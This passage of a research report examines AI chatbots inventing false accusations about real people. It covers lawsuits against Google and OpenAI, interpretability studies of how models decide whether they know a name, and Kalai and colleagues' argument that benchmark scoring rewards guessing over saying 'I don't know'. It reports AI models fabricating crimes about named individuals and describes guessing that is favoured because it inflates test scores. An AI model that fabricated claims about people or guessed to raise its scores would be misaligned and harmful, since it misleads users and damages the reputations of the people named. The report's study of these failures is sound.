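### A canceled concert

The well-known Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was due to play for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, on December 19, 2025. The organizers canceled the concert after members of the public complained because of a Google AI Overview about him. According to MacIsaac's statement of claim, the overview falsely described him as being on the national sex offender registry and having convictions for sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm.

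Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* connects the error to another man with the same last name. The offenses were apparently real, but MacIsaac was not involved in them. The First Nation later apologized publicly. In its letter, quoted in mxdwn's *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy* (2026), it blamed an AI-assisted search that "mistakenly associated you with offences unrelated to you".

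The two outlets differ on the order of events. Narcity reports that the organizers confronted MacIsaac with the summary and then canceled, while mxdwn reports that he learned of the summary when they told him about the cancellation. In either version, nobody seems to have checked the summary against its source pages or a court record before acting.

Riehl was in a much easier position than the organizers. He knew Walters and the foundation, and he had the document that ChatGPT claimed to summarize. He had also chosen to use a chatbot, and it answered only after several warnings that it could not do the job. The organizers had a short factual statement from the search engine that nearly everyone uses, and several people who believed it. If the summary was true and they went ahead, they would have put a sex offender on stage in their community. If it was false and they canceled, most of the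 harm would fall on MacIsaac. Canceling must have felt like the cautious choice, though a phone call to a court or a look at the linked pages would probably have cleared him.

Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* reports that the false summary no longer appears. In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million, a third of it in punitive damages. He dropped the case on July 29 by filing a notice of discontinuance, according to 105.9 The Region (2026). The notice ended the lawsuit without a ruling and doesn't show whether the two sides settled. Unlike Walters, MacIsaac had a canceled concert and a written apology as evidence of harm, but no court will now decide how strong that evidence was.

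### Two men with one name, and two men on one page

The text that reaches the model can explain why it confused MacIsaac with another man who has the same last name. A search for a name returns pages about everyone who has it. News articles usually give a person's full name once and only the last name after that, so an extract from the middle of a court report may contain just "MacIsaac". If the extract also mentions the same part of Canada, the most probable continuation treats the two men as one. A person checking the records could tell them apart by comparing their dates of birth.

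A search would probably have helped Holmen, because it would have found no murder. In MacIsaac's case, the search seems to have supplied the other man's crimes. Search is the usual remedy for invented facts, but it can make a model more likely to confuse people with similar names, and the error then looks better supported because it draws on real pages.

James Keene's case shows that an AI product can make false claims about someone even when it cites a page about the right person. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and was sentenced to ten years. In return for a pardon, he went undercover in prison to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, and his memoir about it became the television series *Black Bird*. In 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" saw AI Overviews with the false claim that he was serving a life sentence, in one version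 for the murders of three women. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that each overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

The model had probably given Keene the crimes and sentence of Hall. Their names are not similar, but their stories are so closely linked that any page about Keene must describe both men, often as "he". Anyone who read such a page would have seen the mistake. Keene alleges that relatives, friends and acquaintances saw the overviews.

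### Whether a disclaimer protects the developer

Nearly every chatbot carries a notice that it can make mistakes. Defamation law generally requires a false statement of fact, so developers argue that a reader who has been warned can't reasonably take a chatbot's answer as fact.

OpenAI won against Walters on the question of whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could have taken ChatGPT's answer as fact. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, counts this as the first of three independent reasons for the ruling. Riehl had seen a warning when he signed up, another in the terms of use, and a third directly below the box he typed in. The result is limited to readers in his position, because he also had the real complaint, he had caught ChatGPT inventing things before, and it had just responded that it could not read the link.

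Walters's lawyers had compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who starts every story with "I don't know if this is true or not". In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, they argued that libel law would look very different if a few disclaimers were enough. The comparison is a good one, because a notice that appears under every answer doesn't help readers pick out the false ones. The warnings about the link were far more useful because they concerned the specific answer Riehl was about to get.

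Google made the same argument against Keene. In January 2026 it told the court that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of their disclaimers, as Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports. It added that users could easily check the linked Wikipedia page. On September 14, Judge Thomas Durkin rejected both points for now. Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed no disclaimer, so the court would have to decide later whether one appeared. Durkin also found that a citation makes readers less likely to check, because it suggests that the summary repeats the cited page. He distinguished the case from Walters's because someone who searches Google for a man's net worth wants "factual information, not AI work product".

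A German court went further in June 2026, after Google's AI Overviews falsely tied two publishing companies to scams. Search engines have some protection when they point to other people's pages, but ASIS International reports that the court treated the overviews as "independent, new, and substantive statements" that only Google could correct. Google again argued that users could check the answers. According to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*, the court replied that the summaries would be pointless if users had to do that.

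Keene could still lose. Durkin was ruling on a motion to dismiss, in which a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Walters also got past that stage, with a one-page order in January 2024, but lost 16 months later, after both sides had produced their evidence. Durkin also dismissed the part of Keene's claim about an overview stating that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is close to the truth.

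### What a public figure must prove

In the United States, a private person who sues for defamation usually has to show that the publisher was at least careless. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, this has little to do with ill will. The plaintiff must show that the particular people responsible for the publication had this state of mind, and must do so with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

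The actual malice test is hard to apply to a chatbot. An editor reads an article before it is published, so a court can ask what the editor knew, but nobody at OpenAI saw the answer about Walters before Riehl did. OpenAI's expert testified that a developer can't check the accuracy of answers that a model writes within seconds, and that predicting every such error is nearly impossible. If that is right, a developer could almost never act with actual malice when its model produces a new falsehood.

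Walters's lawyer argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing the product, because a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public" that makes up false statements about people. According to ABA Journal, Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. She gave weight to OpenAI's work on reducing errors and to its warnings, and therefore found neither negligence nor actual malice, so Walters would have lost even as a private person. He had also testified that the AI's answer did him no harm.

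Plaintiffs since Walters have focused on what the company knew after they complained. Robby Starbuck, the activist Blackburn mentioned at the hearing, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He had complained publicly about Google's chatbot in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee had emailed with him. He wrote to the company again on July 31 and August 12, 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 false statements the chatbot made after those letters, and Google does not claim that any of them are true. They include accusations of rape and claims that he was convicted of violating a restraining order and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg.

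Two strangers raised such claims with Starbuck in person. One sensibly asked him whether the assault allegations were true. The other believed he had taken part in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

Google replied that the early complaints concerned Bard, an older product, and that Starbuck had not shown what his letters contained. It also pointed to its disclaimers. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams let the whole case go ahead in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) explains that Delaware requires only that a claim be conceivable at this stage, a lower bar than the plausibility federal courts require. Adams found it possible that the letters had listed the same falsehoods and that the right people at Google had read them and done nothing.

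The low standard also let in very poor evidence. Starbuck claims that Google's AI admitted to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him and to having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google objected that he could not reasonably call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its confession. Adams answered that, without evidence, she could not rule out that the AI tracked its users or understood its own design. At trial, these admissions should count for little. A model has no access to such a count unless other software supplies it, and a chatbot asked to explain its errors will readily produce a confession, as Gemini did when it apologized for inventing quotations that were actually in the encyclical.

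Keene is also a public figure for this purpose, at least regarding his prison story. He complained to Google three times in the early summer of 2025 and alleges that it apologized each time and called the statements AI errors. On October 14, 2026, he filed an amended complaint, described in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The complaint alleges that in June 2026, a year after he had reported the claim, an overview again described him as serving a life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. Other overviews allegedly called him a "drug/gun dealer" in July and a drug "kingpin" in September. Google has not yet answered these allegations.

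If Keene can prove the June statement, he will have a stronger argument than Starbuck about what the company knew. A company that has apologized for a falsehood knows it is false and can test whether its product still produces it. When each accusation is new, it is less clear what the company knows about the next one. Starbuck's list includes a fictitious ex-wife, a nanny and a shooting, and no letter could have warned Google about all of them. Starbuck would have to persuade a court that Google had to act on the pattern, perhaps by blocking any answer that linked his name to a crime. Such a block would be easy to build for one name, but extending it to every public figure would also suppress much accurate reporting about politicians who have broken the law.

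### The European duty of accuracy

A defamation claim by Holmen would probably have failed in an American court, because defamation requires that someone other than the victim received the statement, and he seems to have been the only reader. The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, which Norway also applies, does not require this. Article 5(1)(d) obliges whoever processes personal data to keep it accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. This duty applies even if the person is not famous and has lost no money, and it does not depend on proof of what an employee knew.

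noyb argues that the answer about Holmen was inaccurate personal data and that OpenAI broke this rule. It treats OpenAI's own warning, that its output may not accurately reflect real people, as an admission that ChatGPT can't comply. It has asked Datatilsynet to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also wants limits on the use of his data during the investigation, and a fine. The maximum is 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*.

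OpenAI's best defense is probably that the rule uses the word "reasonable" and does not demand perfection. The company could repeat what its expert told the Georgia court, that no developer can foresee every false statement a model might make. Deleting the false claim would also be difficult. OpenAI can erase a saved conversation, but the model's weights probably never held a record in which Holmen was a murderer. The model made up the story when he asked about himself, and could make up a different one tomorrow. Fine-tuning might fix the answer to his question without fixing the answer to a slightly different one. Blocking his name altogether would be more reliable, but the chatbot would then also refuse to make true statements about him and anyone who shares his name.

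These difficulties don't excuse sending a template reply to a man the product called a child murderer. After he complained, OpenAI could at least have taken the modest step of testing how often the product repeated the accusation and telling him what it had done about it.

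## How a model decides whether it knows a name

When someone asked ChatGPT about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, it should have replied that it had no information about him. Chatbots often give that answer about unknown people, so something inside the network must separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of this mechanism in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024 and that newer models have long since replaced.

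Their method relies on *features*, recurring patterns in a network's internal activity that researchers can match to something recognizable, such as Michael Jordan or the names of sports. Researchers can measure how active a feature is while the model processes a question, and can turn it up or down to see how the answer changes.

### Declining by default

The researchers first gave the model an unfinished sentence, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without chat formatting. The model had no information about anyone named Michael Batkin, but it completed the sentence with pickleball and explained what pickleball is. Sentences like this nearly always end with a sport, so a sport was bound to be the most probable continuation.

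When researchers asked the model in a chat which sport Batkin played, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Anthropic had trained it not to guess when it answers as an assistant.

The researchers then traced the features behind the apology. Some pushed the model toward naming a sport because the question was about sport. A stronger group, which the researchers labeled "can't answer", pushed toward "I apologize". Features that are active in any chat feed directly into this group, so the model leans toward declining by default in a chat. Features for unfamiliar names push the same way, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

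When the researchers asked the model the same question about Michael Jordan, his name activated features connected with him, which in turn activated features the researchers labeled "known answer" and "known entity". These suppressed both the "can't answer" features and the ones for unfamiliar names, and the model answered "Basketball". The model therefore declines unless a familiar name suppresses that response, so it doesn't have to detect that it lacks information about Batkin.

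To test this, the researchers turned up the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. Instead of an apology, the model gave seemingly random sports, including chess. When they turned the same features down for Jordan, its one-word answer was sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Other tests did not go as expected. Turning up the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

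### A paper that Karpathy did not write

The random sport was an error the researchers had caused, but they also examined one that the model made without interference. When they asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not co-write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model declined.

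None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers turned these down far enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to keep the model from declining, even though it could not correctly name one of his papers.

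This plausibly explains why models invent facts about half-familiar people. The familiarity signal responds to the person rather than to the particular fact being asked about. Once the model is no longer inclined to decline, it writes whatever is most probable, which for a deep-learning researcher is a well-known paper on deep learning. Gemma's invented accusation against Senator Blackburn fits this pattern. ChatGPT's accusation against Holmen fits less well, because an obscure name should have led the model to decline. Perhaps his name was more familiar than it seems, or that version of ChatGPT had little tendency to decline.

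### Earlier evidence from Gemma and Llama

A few months before the Anthropic study, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked the models for facts about each. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest, which probably removed many of the half-familiar names that matter most here.

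They then gave each feature a score:

separation score = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active for every known name and no unknown one would score 1. For features that detect unknown names, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked each feature by its worst score across the four categories, so that a feature that worked only for athletes would not rank first. The best features were in the middle layers of the network. The top "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan", the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

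Next, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. It declined to answer some of them without any interference. When they turned up the "unknown" feature, it declined nearly all the questions in every category. Turning up the "known" feature reduced the refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player named Wilson Brown. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

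The researchers found these features in the version of Gemma that had only been pre-trained, yet the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have reused an existing signal. The "unknown" feature also affects recall. When the researchers strengthened it, the parts of the network that retrieve facts about a name attended less to that name.

Asking the model about its own knowledge worked badly. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the smaller Gemma model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names. A separate feature linked to uncertainty was better at predicting which answers would be wrong, but it scored only 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

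### What newer models do with the signal

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) looked for the signal in twelve newer models from four families, using 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones. A simple detector read the network's activity just before the first word of the answer. In the largest model of each family, it scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on the same scale at separating real names from invented ones.

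One of the models, Gemma-4-12B, often declined to answer. Brzezinka steered it by adding a single pattern of activity while it wrote about athletes. Steering it toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24 to 100 percent. Steering it toward "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73 percent to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. This result is stronger than the one from 2024 because the effect was complete in both directions, but it comes from one model and 42 names in each group.

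The largest models of the other three families (Qwen3 and the Polish Bielik and PLLuM) never declined in 1,600 answers each, even though their networks contained information about which names were familiar. Even Gemma-4 used this information selectively, declining between 52 and 64 percent of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3 percent for cities. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar split, in which some models frequently declined to describe little-known people while others always produced a confident biography.

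Recognition of names therefore seems to be common, while declining depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found further evidence that declining is not every model's starting point. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using questions that had no definite answer or came with a text that didn't contain one. For each question they compared two scores from the model just before it wrote its first token:

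margin = score of the likeliest token that begins an answer − score of the likeliest token that begins an "I don't know"

A positive margin means the model leans toward answering. The margin was positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11 percent in the best model to 41 percent in the worst. The parts of the network that push toward an answer mostly act in earlier layers, while those that push toward declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result.

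This is nearly the opposite of the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the model tends to decline by default and a familiar name removes that tendency. Both findings can be right, because they concern different models and an unanswerable question may contain only familiar names.

Nobody outside the companies can examine the largest current models in this way, but researchers can test how they behave. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) first asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna whether they recognized the names of 995 famous people, and told each model not to guess. The models recognized between 93 and 99 percent of the names.

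In another part of the study, the models read a short text about an ordinary person who shared a celebrity's name and had to label the person's occupation using the text alone. When the text didn't mention a job, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it gave the same label for an invented name. The effect appeared only for celebrities the model recognized. As with Karpathy, a familiar name led the model to answer when it should have declined. Adding a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure eliminated the problem.

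### Causes other than a familiar name

How often a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of fact requested. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models with 15 kinds of question about invented subjects, so the only right response was to decline. For some kinds of fact, a network uses roughly the same simple operation to get from any subject to the answer, and that operation will also produce an answer for a subject that doesn't exist. The closer a kind of fact came to this pattern, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

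Fame alone is also a poor predictor of errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used questions about scientists that paired a right candidate with a wrong one. Models made fewer mistakes when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two, the opposite of what would be expected if they simply favored famous names. The error rate of one GPT configuration fell from 13.5 to 8.2 percent in those cases. The paper attributes the errors to associations between a person and a particular field, award or institution. Such an association probably also determined which paper Claude credited to Karpathy, once the familiar name had allowed it to answer.

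### The limits of looking inside

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. They traced a more readable substitute with 30 million features rather than the original network. The substitute imitates the original imperfectly, and they used it to form hypotheses that they then tested on Claude itself. It left out the attention layers, which move information between words, and took their behavior as given. Researchers at Fudan University have since extended the method to attention, according to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*. Neuronpedia offers the extended method for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model.

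Ferrando and colleagues found their features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that has also drawn criticism. *Position* (2025) cites two large evaluations in which sparse autoencoders did no better than simpler methods at detecting or steering concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. This matters less for the finding about names, because Brzezinka steered refusals without a sparse autoencoder. Forcing a pattern into a network shows that the pattern can change the answer, but it remains uncertain whether models normally use it to decide.

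None of these studies traced a false denial like the ones about Pope Leo XIV, and a familiar name can explain only some of what the chatbots wrote. "Who is the pope?" contains no unfamiliar name, so a model would have little reason to decline and would answer "Francis". Robert Prevost was known as a cardinal before his election. A signal that a model has facts about him doesn't show whether those facts are still true, which may be why Gemini still described him as a cardinal in 2026.

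"Leo XIV" is harder to explain. The name may have looked like a mistaken version of "Leo XIII" to a model trained before the election, much as "Turquoise Submarine" looked like a mistaken version of a real song's title. But an unfamiliar name should have led ChatGPT to reply that it had no information, not that there was no such pope. Claude's "can't answer" features are active both when the model lacks information and when it corrects a user's premise. If ChatGPT has similar features, an unfamiliar name could produce either response.

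The measure Nguyen and colleagues used would classify the same denial differently, because it counts "No" and "In fact" as ways to begin an answer. To find out which description is better, someone would have to ask a model about Leo XIV, Prevost and an invented pope, and alter its features each time. Gemma 2 would suit this test, since its weights are public and Google released it before Leo's election.

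## Why models guess, and how often current ones are wrong

Many models answer questions about people they have no information on, even when their networks carry a signal that the name is unfamiliar. Kalai and colleagues argue that, regardless of a model's internal workings, training it to imitate text produces false statements even if every sentence in the text is true. Developers then use tests to compare models, and these give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing than by giving that answer. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI, which competes on the same tests.

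### Three wrong birthdays

In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew the date. On three tries it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the fall.

The researchers also asked three models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which he completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT named the right university but the wrong year. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama placed it at MIT in 2007. All three gave wrong titles that would suit a machine-learning researcher. None had searched the web.

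A birthday is a cleaner test than a dissertation because a model can't infer it from other facts about the person. A model can work out roughly what Kalai's dissertation was about from his other papers, but if it has not seen his birthday, it has about one chance in 365 of guessing it.

### Judging statements and writing them

A model trained only on true text could avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by only repeating sentences from that text. But pre-training teaches the model to match the whole range of what people write, including sentences it has never seen.

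To show that this leads to errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task that they call *Is-It-Valid*, in which a judge labels statements true or false, one at a time. Each statement is equally likely to be a true one from the same source as the training text or a plausible falsehood picked at random. A language model can serve as the judge because it assigns a probability to every statement. It labels a statement true when that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements.

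The paper then proves a lower bound on how often the model writes falsehoods:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It compares the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold with the share of the training text that does, and it is zero when they match.

The factor of 2 comes from how often the same falsehood appears in each task. If the model labels a falsehood true, it writes that falsehood with a probability above 1/|E|. The judging task presents it with a probability of 1/(2|E|), less than half as high, because half the statements in that task are true and the rest are spread evenly over all |E| falsehoods.

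The model can also wrongly reject true statements because it gives them very low probabilities. If δ is small, low-probability statements make up about as much of the model's output as they do of the training text. Only a little of that output can be true, since there are few true statements among them and each has a tiny probability, so the rest is false.

For a birthday that the training text never mentions, the judge can only guess and is wrong half the time. The bound is about twice the judge's error rate, so it puts the model's error rate for such birthdays close to 100 percent. That result is unsurprising, but the same bound also covers errors that missing facts don't cause.

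Models also make errors on questions that need no outside information, such as counting letters. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate tries. The correct answer is 1. The model processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out letter by letter and gets it right. A better model can therefore remove this kind of error, but no model can work out a person's birthday without having been given that information.

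Pre-training tends to keep δ small. If the model gave too much probability to all the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down together would improve its predictions, and training makes adjustments of that kind. This fits OpenAI's own results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The bound implies that a base model that never made factual errors would be badly calibrated.

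### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) estimates how often a model will face a question about a fact it never saw. Its method goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. The 2025 paper extends this result to questions and "I don't know" answers.

Suppose the training text contains 10,000 statements of someone's birthday. In 2,000 of them, perhaps from obituaries, the text gives that person's birthday nowhere else. The other 8,000 concern people like Einstein, whose birthdays come up repeatedly. The paper calls the share of facts that appear once the *singleton rate*:

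singleton rate = facts that appear exactly once / all statements = 2,000 / 10,000 = 20%

If we remove one of the 10,000 statements at random, there is a 20 percent chance that it was the only mention of that birthday. A new question is like the removed statement, as long as people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them. So about 20 percent of new questions should concern a birthday the model has never seen. A model that always answers will get 364 out of 365 of those wrong, for an overall error rate of 19.9 percent.

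In this calculation, an ideal model would remember the birthdays of everyone in the 2,000 single mentions. It would make its errors on people the text left out, and the number of single mentions indicates how many such people there are. Real models may also forget facts they saw only once, which would add to the errors.

The figure of 20 percent depends on several assumptions:

- Birthdays follow no pattern, and each date is equally likely.
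- The training text is accurate and states each birthday in a single format.
- People ask about birthdays in the proportions in which the text mentions them.
- The model is calibrated in the sense above, so δ is zero.
- The model always gives a date, because the training text never answers "I don't know".

Even then, 20 percent is an expectation and not a guaranteed minimum. For N training statements, the guarantee in the paper holds with a probability of at least 99 percent and has an extra term for sampling error:

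error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 10,000 statements, the extra term is about 0.90, so the right-hand side is negative and the formula gives no useful lower bound on the error rate. With the same singleton rate, the lower bound is 7.7 percent for a million statements and 18 percent for 100 million.

The theory also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on Kalai and Vempala's framework, points out that the framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it correctly stated something that Wikipedia leaves out. By the same definition, "The pope is Francis" is a fact for a model whose training text ended in 2024. The bound therefore helps explain invented answers about little-known people, but not why models named Francis as pope after his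 death, because that answer was neither rare nor false in their training text.

### Why a guess pays

Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it has never seen a person's birthday, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining guesses largely on how developers score their models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score, and a guess at a birthday adds 1/365 of a point on average.

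The researchers describe two hypothetical models with the same information. One signals when it is uncertain, and the other always guesses instead. The guessing model will score higher on almost every well-known test, so a company that uses those tests to choose which version to release will pick it.

The researchers looked at ten widely used tests in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The researchers argue that a new test of hallucination would do little good if all the tests used to judge models still reward guessing.

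Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the model's answer is right, then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model gains from answering if and only if its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which must be an error, since its own formula gives 3.) The table shows a model's expected score at three levels of confidence.

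| Chance of being right | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 90% | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.6 | 0 |

India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine also deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Test takers know the penalty in advance, and the researchers want models to be told it too. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and its ranking will depend on whether its developer guessed the penalty correctly.

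In May 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The new title emphasizes the scoring argument, which is probably right because scoring is the part people can change.

### Objections to the argument

Users may not want a chatbot that often answers "I don't know". Leading chatbots stopped declining NewsGuard's questions within a year, and leaderboards seem unlikely to explain such a sudden change. Companies want people to keep using their products, and if that incentive is strong enough, they will train models to answer regardless of what the tests reward.

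The paper partly answers this. Because the threshold is part of the instructions, the same model could guess freely in a pub quiz and hold back on a medical question. A model can also answer less precisely, with "sometime in the fall" instead of a date. In a product with web search, a model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer instead of saying "I don't know". For such products, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper about a test described below, recommends models that seldom guess. Kalai and colleagues add that search alone won't solve the problem, because the usual scoring still rewards a guess when a search fails.

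Another objection is that confidence is hard to measure, and a threshold of 75 percent is useless if a model's confidence is unrelated to how often it is right. The proposal avoids some of this difficulty because the model only has to decide whether to answer, without reporting a number. Testers can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check that the share of wrong answers falls as the threshold rises.

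The harder cases are confident errors, which Elbadry and colleagues found for facts that had changed since training. A model that assigns a very high probability to "Francis" would name him at any threshold, so penalizing errors would prevent few outdated answers. It should prevent more wrong birthdays, because there the model spreads its probability over many dates.

A third objection is that the bound applies to base models, and ChatGPT's users don't talk to a base model. Kalai and colleagues agree, and point out that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. In a summary for OpenAI's website, they list the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception, because models can abstain. They also expect that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, since some questions have no available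 answer.

This leaves the scoring argument to explain why finished chatbots still guess, and the evidence for it is thinner. The 2025 paper supports it with arithmetic and the survey of ten tests, but reports no experiment that trains two copies of a model under different scoring rules and compares how often they make things up. Still, models with similar accuracy differ greatly in how often they guess, which suggests that developers have considerable control over guessing.

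### What the tests ask

The best-known tests of factual recall ask short questions with one right answer and don't let the model search, so they measure what the model learned in training, unlike the broadcasters' news audits. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions on subjects such as history, science, art, geography and television. OpenAI made the questions difficult on purpose, and GPT-4o and the Claude models of the time got fewer than half right. The paper leaves open whether models that do well on short answers also do well on long ones, which can contain dozens of claims.

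Some of the reference answers in SimpleQA were wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) filtered and corrected the set, leaving 1,000 questions. On this version, Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1 percent correctly, up from 54.5 percent for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The announcement gives only the share of correct answers, not how many of the rest were false.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test built from questions that interest many users. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4 percent of them correctly from memory and scored 83.8 percent on a separate test with search. The two tests use different questions, so the gap does not measure how much search helps.

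The rules for choosing the FACTS questions also exclude most of the cases in this report. Wikipedia must support every answer, which rules out Arve Hjalmar Holmen and nearly everyone else without a public role. The facts must be permanent or tied to a date in the question, so "Who was the US president in 1995?" qualifies but "Who is the pope?" does not. These rules are sensible for a test that should give the same results next year, but a high score is therefore little reassurance about private people or recent events.

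Anthropic has reported wrong answers separately for some of its models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions. Without search, the model got 60.1 percent right and was unsure about 12.9 percent, which leaves 27 percent wrong. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41 percent right.

### Scores from AA-Omniscience

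For the newest models, the most useful independent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test covers business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) published 600 of the questions, a tenth of the total, and kept the rest private. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Kalai and colleagues propose the same penalty for wrong answers when the confidence threshold is 50 percent. The total, on a scale from −100 to 100, is the *net score*.

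The company also reports a *hallucination rate*, and the name is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all questions the model did not answer correctly

The hallucination rate is the share of a model's failures, not of all its answers, that were false statements. A model that got 98 percent of questions right and guessed wrongly on the other 2 percent would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent. *AA-Omniscience* reported a rate of 81 percent for GPT-5 in November 2025, though the model answered about 49 percent of the questions wrongly.

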